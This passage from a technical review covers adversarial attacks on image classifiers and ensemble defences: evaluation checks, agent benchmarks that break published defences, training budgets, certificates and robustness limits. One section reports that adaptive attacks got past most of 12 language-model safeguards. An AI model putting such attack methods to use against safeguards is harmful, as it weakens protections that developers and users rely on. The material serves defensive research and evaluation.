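Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of these two, the designers' attack found the planted perturbation on only 4% of images because the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. That defence's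 accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but its designers had told it to move away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not catch this because the altered model classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. Four stronger attacks broke their defences but failed the test, which suggests that an even better attack may exist.

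The method can be adapted to ensembles. One of the 13 defences combines several final layers, and Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with an ensemble of new ones. An ensemble of separate networks would need a new final layer for each member and would keep its combining rule. A pass would show only that the attack can find one kind of planted weakness, because the members might pull the attack in conflicting directions on the real task but not on the simpler one.

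### AI agents as attackers

Defenders estimating how much effort to expect from an attacker should account for AI agents. Adaptive attacks used to require an expert who could read the code and design something new, but agents can now do part of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the code of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. Together, the agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of those in real research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences in research code.

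The test described in the preprint has 75 defences, of which 51 are real implementations and 24 are exercises. An agent breaks a defence by reducing its accuracy to less than half the original figure. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, and testing all the defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card.

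The best agent in the preprint, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It ran 31 properly and made 22 differentiable, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the library does not have. These failures were mostly programming problems, and a defender should not count on them for protection.

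Some of the remaining defences may also be fairly robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept just over half of its ordinary accuracy under their 20-step attack, so an agent that carried out the same attack perfectly would not have broken it by this definition.

Agents have improved since then, so the 37% is probably well below what they can do now. They can also invent new attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents that repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attack algorithms for language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such agents as the minimum standard for testing defences.

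This makes it hard to justify assuming that attackers of image defences will use only standard tools. An adaptive attack attempt may cost a few dollars and take less than an hour. A defender can run the same agents before release, but their failure to break the defence would not prove that it is robust.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that expert humans were still regularly better at getting past language-model safeguards than the automated attacks of late 2025. It also tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Well-resourced adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

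## What budget should the models be trained for when the attacker's is unknown?

Adversarial training requires a budget, so developers must choose one even when they don't know how strong attacks will be. Training for a small budget leaves a network vulnerable to larger attacks, while training for a large one reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In current experiments, the best compromise is a budget near the top of the range the developer expects. An ensemble of members trained for different budgets might protect better across that range, but researchers have hardly tested this. No budget reliably protects against other kinds of change, such as warping the image.

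### Training for one budget and facing another

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, varied both budgets. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each ℓ∞ budget from 0 to 12 colour levels (out of 255), then attacked all thirteen networks with 20-step PGD. These are the accuracies for six of them:

| Attack budget | Trained for 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
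|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 56.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 66.9% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 19.4% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 4.3% | 15.5% | 31.2% | 35.7% | 39.3% |

The network trained for 2 levels does well against attacks of 2 levels but very badly against attacks of 8. Compared with it, the network trained for 12 levels scores 35 points higher under the largest attack, but 7 points lower at 2 levels and 5 points lower with no attack.

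The network that best resisted a given attack was trained for a larger budget than the attack's. Training for 4 levels worked best against attacks of 2, and training for 8 worked best against attacks of 4. Sridhar and colleagues call this overdesigning and recommend raising the training budget above the expected attack until accuracy under that attack starts to fall. Overdesigning may help because networks resist attacks on their training images better than attacks on new ones, so training needs a safety margin.

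*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports the opposite. Of five networks trained for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels, the one trained for 4 was the most robust to attacks of 8. With some improvements, it kept 59.3% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD. The result is weak evidence for training below the expected budget, because the training method was different and PGD alone cannot rule out gradient masking.

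The table probably understates how much large training budgets reduce accuracy when there is no attack. The undefended network's 85.6% is low for CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2%. The network trained for 12 levels also loses 12.5 points over the first 2 levels of attack, about twice as many as over any later 2 levels, which suggests its 83.5% is unusually high. The reduction was clearer on photographs with ordinary flaws such as noise, where average accuracy was 82.0% for the network trained for 2 levels and 69.4% for the one trained for 12.

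Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, explain why one budget for all images can be too large. If two images of different classes are 10 units apart and training allows changes of 6, some points between them should have both labels. Their method sets a separate budget for each image:

1. Find a perturbation that just changes the network's answer.
2. Shorten any perturbation that is longer than the average to the average length.
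3. Shrink all of them to 90% of their length and train on the results.

Perturbations of length 1, 2 and 6 would become 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes similar methods. One trains on small perturbations first and larger ones later, and another tries several budgets on each image and uses the smallest that fools the network.

### Choosing by worst-case regret

A developer who does not know which attack budgets are likely can compare networks by regret, the gap between a network's accuracy at a given budget and the best accuracy any available network achieves at that budget. A network's worst-case regret is its largest regret over the range of budgets the developer cares about.

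For attacks of up to 12 levels, the best choice in the grid above is to train the network for 10 levels, which gives the lowest worst-case regret, 5.5 points. The worst-case regret is 8.1 points when training for 8 or 12 levels, 24 for 4 levels and 35 for 2. If attacks never exceed 8 levels, training for 8 is best, with a worst-case regret of 4.2 points.

These numbers depend on the quality of the attacks. If PGD misses weaknesses in one network, that network's measured accuracy is too high, which lowers its regret and raises the other networks'. Regret also weights every budget equally, so a developer who thinks the largest attacks are unlikely may prefer a smaller training budget.

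### Mixing members trained for different budgets

An ensemble could contain one member for small attacks and another for large ones. Direct tests of this idea are rare. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *MAT*, trained several copies of a network, each on FGSM images of a different strength, and combined them by a weighted vote. They compared this ensemble with one network trained at a single strength and one trained on all the strengths together. The table shows average accuracy over a range of attack strengths:

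| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 53.7% | 5.8% | 82.1% |
| One network, one strength | 65.9% | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| One network, several strengths | 65.8% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| Ensemble, one strength per member | 75.4% | 61.9% | 97.4% |

The ensemble did best everywhere, but on CIFAR-10 it took four times the computation of one network. When Song and colleagues shrank its members until the whole ensemble took about as much computation as a single network, it did worse than the single network trained on several strengths. They did not test an ensemble whose members all had the same training strength, so the gain may come from the ensemble's size rather than its mix of training strengths. The attacks were also one-step FGSM computed on a separate network, which is much weaker than what an attacker who can see the members could use.

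Sridhar and colleagues' grid gives a rough idea of what mixing could achieve against a stronger attacker. A randomised ensemble is at least as accurate as the average of its members, so a random draw between the networks trained for 4 and 12 levels should keep at least 44.4% accuracy at 8 levels, compared with 48.8% for the single network trained for 8. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula, the draw would match the single network only if the attacker had to guess which member to target on about 9% of images. The figure for the first two members of Dbouk and Shanbhag's own ensemble was about 5%.

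A majority vote among networks trained for 4, 8 and 12 levels works only if at least two of them withstand the attack. If their weaknesses overlap heavily, the vote will be about as accurate as the second-best member at each budget. In the grid, that is usually the network trained for 8, so the developer would run three networks for about the accuracy of that one alone.

Joint training might produce members that complement each other better, so the question needs an experiment. Suppose a developer tests four ensembles of three members under white-box attack and gets these results, which are invented:

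| Attack budget | All trained for 4 | All for 8 | All for 12 | One each for 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 86% | 80% | 87% |
| 4 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 69% |
| 8 | 38% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 12 | 16% | 33% | 41% | 35% |
| Worst-case regret | 25 points | 8 points | 10 points | 6 points |

The mixed ensemble has the lowest worst-case regret, although it is not the best at any single budget. If its accuracy at 12 levels were only 30%, its regret would be 11 points, and the developer should instead train all three members for 8 levels. The choice therefore depends on the mixed ensemble's accuracy under the largest attacks, when its weaker members are most likely to fail.

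### Changes of an unexpected kind

Attackers may also make changes that no ℓ∞ budget describes well. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces attacks that add fog, snow or patterned noise to an image, warp it, or alter its compressed JPEG form. An optimiser chooses the details of each change, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes, to make the model misclassify the image.

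Each score is the sum of a network's accuracies at six sizes of an attack, divided by the sum that adversarial training against that attack can achieve, and multiplied by 100. This makes different attacks comparable. A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate as one trained against the attack. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that were absent from training.

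| ℓ∞ training budget, in colour levels | Accuracy without attack | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training budget from 4 to 16 levels makes the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to other kinds. Training for too large a budget can therefore do harm when the developer is wrong about the kind of attack. Training with ℓ2 perturbations transferred better to other attacks, with a top score of 50.7, although that network was only 76.8% accurate on ordinary images.

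Worst-case results were poorer in a larger comparison, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It expresses regret as a competitiveness ratio, which is the network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack. The highest average ratio for any network was 67.8, but the highest worst-case ratio was 3.3. Every network did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

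The worst case is a harsh measure because it depends on a single attack at a single strength, but an attacker who can choose among attacks will choose that one. Attacks that shift or warp pixels were the hardest to resist. More training data improved the average but left the worst case about the same. In a separate test, the two smaller ResNets generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones.

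### A bound on the damage from stronger attacks

What can a developer do in training about attacks that are stronger than expected? Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, treat a threat model as the set of altered versions of an image that an attacker may use. The developer trains against a set S, and the real attacker has a larger set T that contains all of S. The network first turns an image x into a list of features, h(x), and a final part turns the features into an answer. The variation of the features over T is

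V(h, T) = average over images of [ maximum of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ over x₁ and x₂ in T ]

Dai and colleagues proved that

average loss under T − average loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how much the final part can magnify a difference in features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the answer. The original image and the attacker's worst version of it both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation for that image. Their losses therefore differ by at most ρσ times that variation. The original also belongs to S, so the worst loss within S is at least the original's loss.

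The bound can be very loose. If the right-hand side is 2, the theorem allows the cross-entropy loss to rise by 2, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct class by more than seven.

The developer also cannot calculate the variation over T without knowing T. For linear features, doubling an ℓ∞ budget doubles the variation, so reducing it over S also reduces it over T. No such theorem exists for deep networks. In 315 saved versions of 15 ResNet-18s, increasing the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72, but other networks could behave differently.

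This suggests adding the variation over S to the training loss:

minimise the average of [ max L(f(x′), y) + λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ], with x′ and x″ in S

Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255, with and without this penalty. StAdv, one of the attacks not used in training, moves pixels by small distances. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack they tried, which also included larger ℓ2 changes and shifts in colour.

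| Training | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| With the penalty (λ = 0.5) | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

Dai and colleagues' penalty is a poor trade-off against larger ℓ∞ attacks, because the network gains under 6 points at 12/255 and loses 10 on ordinary images. In Sridhar and colleagues' grid, raising the training budget from 8 to 12 levels gained 8 points at 12, though under a weaker attack. Dai and colleagues did not compare their penalty with that option. The penalty is more useful against StAdv, which a larger ℓ∞ budget does not address directly.

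### Updating a network as attacks appear

Another option is to train for the known attacks and update the network when a new one appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that training on only the new attack makes the network less robust to the earlier ones. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks, then against StAdv alone for ten more passes through the data. They repeated this with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits from their values on the original image, much like the variation penalty.

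| Training | ℓ2, before update | StAdv, before | ℓ2, after | StAdv, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 69.7% | 2.1% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| With the penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% |

The penalty made the network much better prepared for StAdv and reduced the loss of ℓ2 robustness from 24 points to under 8. Before the update, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 2 points.

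After two more updates, for ℓ∞ and colour attacks, the best version with the penalty classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four attacks. Each update mixed old attacks with the new one and took about three hours. Training a network from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image raised this to 37.4%, but took 61 hours in total, compared with 27 for the updated version. Training from scratch also did better on the two other datasets.

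Updating helps only after the defender learns of an attack. The same paper tested a network trained only for 8/255 against twelve attacks, including eight from Kaufmann and colleagues' later version of Kang and colleagues' test. The network kept 51.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and between 21% and 76% under each of the eight. When the attacker could use whichever of the twelve attacks worked best on each image, accuracy fell to 1.3%, and the penalty raised it only to 5.5%.

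With an ensemble, a developer could add a new member for each new attack and leave the old members unchanged. This avoids forgetting, but under majority voting, one specialist cannot correct the ensemble's output when all the other members fail.

### Several attacks on security classifiers

Software that detects malware, spam and network intrusions often uses ensembles. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested ensembles of neural networks, of decision trees and of both together. On a network-intrusion dataset, two attacks that need only the classifier's decisions fooled the tree-based and combined ensembles at least 96% of the time. They also built an adaptive attack that searches for the best mixture of several attacks. It succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble on that dataset.

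Their defence also uses optimised weights, but these apply to the attacks used in adversarial training and not to the members of an ensemble. A search procedure tries different weights and keeps those that let the classifier resist all the attacks on as many inputs as possible. The table shows the share of attacks that each training method stopped when the attacker used the adaptive attack:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Strongest attack on each input | Optimised weights |
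|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% |
| Twitter spam | 38.7% | 45.3% | 82.3% |
| Windows malware | 14.7% | 0.6% | 91.0% |
| Android malware traffic | 48.7% | 55.3% | 83.3% |

Optimising the weights helps against these attacks. However, every figure in the table equals the result for the most successful of the six attacks tested, so the adaptive attack did no better than using that attack alone. An attacker who could choose the best of the six for each input would do at least as well, and probably better. The defence had also trained on all six, so the test does not show how it would perform against an attack it had not trained on.

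## What can be proved about an ensemble, and where must robustness end?

A certificate proves that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer to a particular input, whatever the attacker knows and however long they try. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, so if certified accuracy is 40% and the best known attack leaves the model with 55% accuracy, the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

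Certificates show that a few extra members help, usually by a small amount, and that most of the benefit comes from the first three to five members. Some limits on robustness hold for every classifier, including an ensemble of any size.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A simple certifier tracks the range of every number inside the network. If an attacker can move an input value x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the output of a unit that computes 2x − 1 must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The certifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for each logit. If the lowest possible logit for "cat" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

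The certifier ignores the links between units when it computes their ranges. The difference between two copies of that unit is always zero, but the certifier allows anything from −0.4 to 0.4. It may therefore fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies one that is not robust.

An exact answer is much harder to get. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, each unit is either on or off, so 100 units have about 10³⁰ on–off patterns. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that certifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them. Certifying an ensemble cannot be easier in general, because a vote among identical copies of a network gives the same output as one copy.

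Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, proved a related result for a defender who picks the best member after the attacker has committed to a random mixture of perturbations. Even deciding whether one perturbation fools every member on a single image is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and exact methods do work on very small ensembles.

### A vote is safe up to the median radius

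The easiest way to certify a majority vote is to certify each member separately and count the votes that cannot change. Suppose five members all classify a picture as a cat, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A perturbation smaller than 0.5 cannot change the last three votes, which are a majority, so the ensemble's decision is safe up to the median radius, 0.5. Adding two members with radii of 0.3 and 0.6 leaves the median at 0.5, so more members of the same quality do not extend this guarantee.

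The vote may be more robust than guaranteed. In the linear model, five perpendicular members with a margin of 1 each have a radius of 1, and counting guarantees only the same radius for their vote. But an attacker needs a change of 1.73 to flip three of them and so change the vote.

Even with this method, an ensemble can have certificates for more images than any of its members. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, three members each have certificates for 50 of 100 images. The first covers images 1 to 50, the second 26 to 75, and the third 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Two members cover each of the first 75 images, so the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%.

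That is the best possible result for three such members. If each of M members covers a share a of the images, the vote can cover at most 2Ma/(M + 1), because each image it covers needs certificates from at least (M + 1)/2 members. If each member covers 20%, the vote always covers less than 40%, however many members there are. If they all cover the same images, the vote covers no more than a single member does. Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve on a single member with realistic datasets.

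### A cascade can lose its members' guarantees

Some ensembles use certificates to choose which member's answer to return. A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. Mangal and colleagues showed that the proof for that answer does not carry over to the whole system.

Suppose the first member has no certificate for a picture and the second predicts "cat" with one, so the cascade answers "cat". The attacker makes a small change within the budget, and the first member now predicts "dog" with a certificate. Both certificates are valid, but the cascade's answer has changed to "dog".

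They built an attack on this weakness and ran it against published cascades of two to seven members, using ℓ∞ budgets:

| Dataset and budget | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member. Their results support this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where every cascade they attacked stayed above its best member's certified accuracy, although a stronger attack might lower those accuracies. The certified accuracy claimed for the cascade was false in every case.

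### Certifying the members together

Counting assumes that every member's worst perturbation could happen at once. A joint certificate checks what a single perturbation can do to the whole ensemble. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) did this by treating the members and the layer averaging their scores as one large network, which an existing certifier could handle.

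In one experiment on MNIST, each ensemble member was trained to resist attacks on only some of the ten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, certified accuracy was 72.7% for a single network trained on all digits, 78.1% for an average of two members, 85.3% for five and 85.6% for ten. When five members were certified separately, their majority vote could be certified on almost no images, because each member specialised in two digits and three of them rarely had certificates for the same image.

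The single network was a weak comparison. One network that Mangal and colleagues used had a certified accuracy of 95.5% on MNIST at the same budget, well above that of the ensemble of ten. The ensemble's last five members added only 0.3 percentage points.

Jonas and Evans also tried an exact solver on a two-layer and a three-layer network. It finished more than 90 of 100 test digits within four minutes each, but became too slow for networks of useful size. Even their faster method worked only on very small models.

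Joint certificates also depend on the members' weights. A certifier can bound a member's lead from below with a linear function of the input, and large coefficients weaken the guarantee. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) proposes choosing weights that make the members' coefficients partly cancel, and notes that equal weights may not achieve this when there are few members.

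### An average can be worse than all its members

Averaging logits needs a joint certificate because the members' own robust accuracies guarantee nothing about the average. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear members and two inputs. Member 1 scores an input by adding its two numbers, and member 2 by subtracting the second from the first. A positive score is correct for both inputs:

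| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each member classifies one of the two inputs correctly, and still does under any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.71, so each has a robust accuracy of 50%. Their average misclassifies both inputs, even without an attack. Choosing one of the two members at random would give the right answer half the time.

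This can happen only because each member is badly wrong about one of the inputs. If every member classifies an image correctly under all perturbations within the budget, the correct class has the highest logit in each member and therefore the highest average. An average of logits is thus guaranteed to be correct up to the smallest of its members' radii. For the five members with radii from 0.2 to 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a vote.

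### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it needs only their answers. The system adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than R can alter it:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

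Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 if 60% of the noisy copies give the same answer, 0.64 if 90% do and 1.16 if 99% do.

The probability must be estimated by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

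An ensemble can raise p. Under noise, each member's lead for the correct class varies from copy to copy, and the answer is wrong whenever the lead falls below zero. Averaging the logits of M members keeps the mean lead the same but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(M − 1)) / M

where ζ is the correlation between the members' leads. The ratio levels off at ζ as members are added.

If there are two classes and the lead follows a normal distribution, the radius equals σ times the mean lead divided by the lead's standard deviation. Averaging M members therefore multiplies the radius by √(M/(1 + (M − 1)ζ)), the same factor as in the linear model, with ζ in place of the cosine. At ζ = 0.5, the factor is 1.22 for three members, 1.29 for five and 1.35 for ten, and it approaches 1.41 as more are added.

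Taking more noisy copies of each image does not have this effect. It gives a more precise estimate of p but leaves p unchanged.

### How much do extra members add?

Horváth and colleagues combined ten ResNet-110 networks, which differed only in their random seeds, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. Each cell shows the change from one member to ten:

| How the members were trained | Average radius | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certified at radius 1.75 |
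|---|---|---|---|
| On noisy images | 0.535 → 0.648 | 22.0% → 29.8% | 6.6% → 9.6% |
| Also to answer consistently under noise | 0.708 → 0.756 | 36.0% → 38.6% | 16.4% → 19.8% |
| On noisy images under attack | 0.707 → 0.730 | 37.2% → 38.8% | 23.4% → 25.0% |

The ensemble increased the average radius by 21% with the simplest training method, but by only 7% and 3% with the other two. As with adversarial training, combining members helped least when each was already fairly robust. Ensembles of three to five members gave most of the improvement. On ImageNet, three ResNet-50s trained for consistency raised the average radius from 1.02 to 1.11.

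The certificates in the last column, for an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, also cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because changes within that budget have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The best ensemble in the table therefore has a guaranteed accuracy of about 25% at 8/255. That is roughly half the accuracy that good adversarially trained networks keep under attack, but no future attack can lower it, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

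In these tests, three ResNet-20s trained on noisy images also had a larger average radius than one ResNet-110 with about twice as many weights as the three combined. Certifying one image with ten members and 100,000 noisy copies takes a million passes. Horváth and colleagues fixed the radius in advance and stopped early on easy cases, which cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, trained members to differ, as the designers of DVERGE had done, but with certificates in mind. They proved that an average of members cannot be fooled within an ℓ2 distance r if, for every wrong class,

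r · G + βr² ≤ lead

The lead is the average confidence in the correct class minus that in the wrong one. G is the length of the average gradient of this lead, and β limits how fast the members' gradients can change. G is smaller when the members' gradients point in different directions. Smoothing keeps β below 2/σ², but at σ = 0.5 that bound is 8, and since the lead is at most 1, the condition cannot guarantee a radius above 0.35. The condition was therefore used to design the training, and the smoothing formula was used for the certificates.

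Their training method adds two penalties, one on the length of the sum of each pair's gradients and one on small leads. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for members trained on noisy images under attack:

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Three, averaged | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Three, averaged, with the penalties | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

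At radius 1.5, combining three networks added 2.3 points and the penalties added another 6.1. Some of those 6.1 points may be possible without an ensemble, because the gradient penalty also shrinks each member's own gradient. On ImageNet, the penalties raised accuracy at radius 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4%, but lowered accuracy at radius zero from 55.2% to 49.8%.

Ensembles no longer have the best certified results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method beats both of these ensembles on ImageNet. The only methods in the comparison that it does not beat use diffusion models, a type of image generator, and take 9 to 12 times as long.

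The newest ensemble method trains each member with a different amount of noise, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base level. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) report in *CEAR* that it achieves higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods. They also note that existing ensembles lose certified accuracy steeply at larger attack budgets. Part of their design aims to hide gradients from attackers, which does not strengthen a certificate.

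### Half the distance between two classes

Better certificates can prove robustness only up to a limit. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance d apart. An attacker with a budget of d/2 or more can turn either picture into the image halfway between them. Whatever the classifier answers for that image is wrong for at least one of the two originals. Randomizing the classifier does not help, because the probabilities of answering "cat" and "dog" cannot add up to more than one.

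This argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to an ensemble of any size as well as to a single network. In the extreme case, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square.

A defender can use the same argument to calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy for a particular dataset. The defender finds pairs of test images from different classes that are no more than 2ε apart, using each image only once. Each pair causes at least one error, so three such pairs among 100 images limit robust accuracy to 97%. The real limit may be lower, since images outside the test set could be closer together.

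At 8/255, this limit should rarely matter for photographs, because the two pictures would have to differ by no more than 16 levels in every colour value and would look almost the same. The limit therefore cannot explain why most ensembles in this literature lose about half their accuracy at that budget.

### When the right answer changes

Fort argued that a classifier is not wrong to change its answer when an attack changes what people see. Such cases are much clearer at large budgets, where an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into something like an 8. Filling the gaps in the 3 takes 16 dark pixels, an ℓ2 change of about 4. Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 search for shared adversarial directions in MNIST networks allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 5.

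If people would change their answer on 5% of images under some permitted attack, a classifier that always agrees with them can reach at most 95% robust accuracy. A classifier with higher robust accuracy must keep its answer on some images where people would change theirs. A certificate has the same problem, because it proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is still right.

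In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images in small ways that provably could not change certified models' predictions, but people gave the altered images a different label. Adding members to an ensemble could worsen this mismatch if it makes the ensemble keep its original answer under larger changes.

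Something similar may happen at smaller budgets on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data. Their scaling laws predict that it will level off below 100%. In a small study, people also made mistakes on the attacked images, partly because some of those images no longer matched their original labels. This is better evidence for Fort's argument than the two pictures from the lecture, but an extrapolated curve cannot show exactly where the accuracy will level off.

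### Limits that depend on the data

Other theorems go further and show that almost every input must be close to an error. They rely on a fact about spaces with many dimensions. Suppose that each of an input's 3,072 numbers independently follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. However those errors are arranged, the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of one is at least

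Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + ε)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The result is 9% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and 75% at 3. A typical input of this kind has a length of about 55, so a change of about 5% of that length is enough to cause an error on three-quarters of inputs.

An ensemble could raise this limit only by making fewer ordinary mistakes, and that would not help much. If its error rate is 1%, an attacker can make it misclassify at least half of all inputs by changing each by a distance of at most 2.3. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that distance only to 3.1.

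Published theorems of this type all make assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) puts the two classes on two spheres, one inside the other. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2019) covers a broader family of distributions in which, as with the normal distribution, any sizeable set of inputs is close to nearly all the others.

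Photographs may not be like this. If each class formed a tight cluster far from the rest, a classifier could put all its errors in the empty space between clusters and be robust to changes of almost half the distance between them. People also seem to recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255, which suggests that errors at that budget are not inevitable, although human robustness cannot be tested with PGD.
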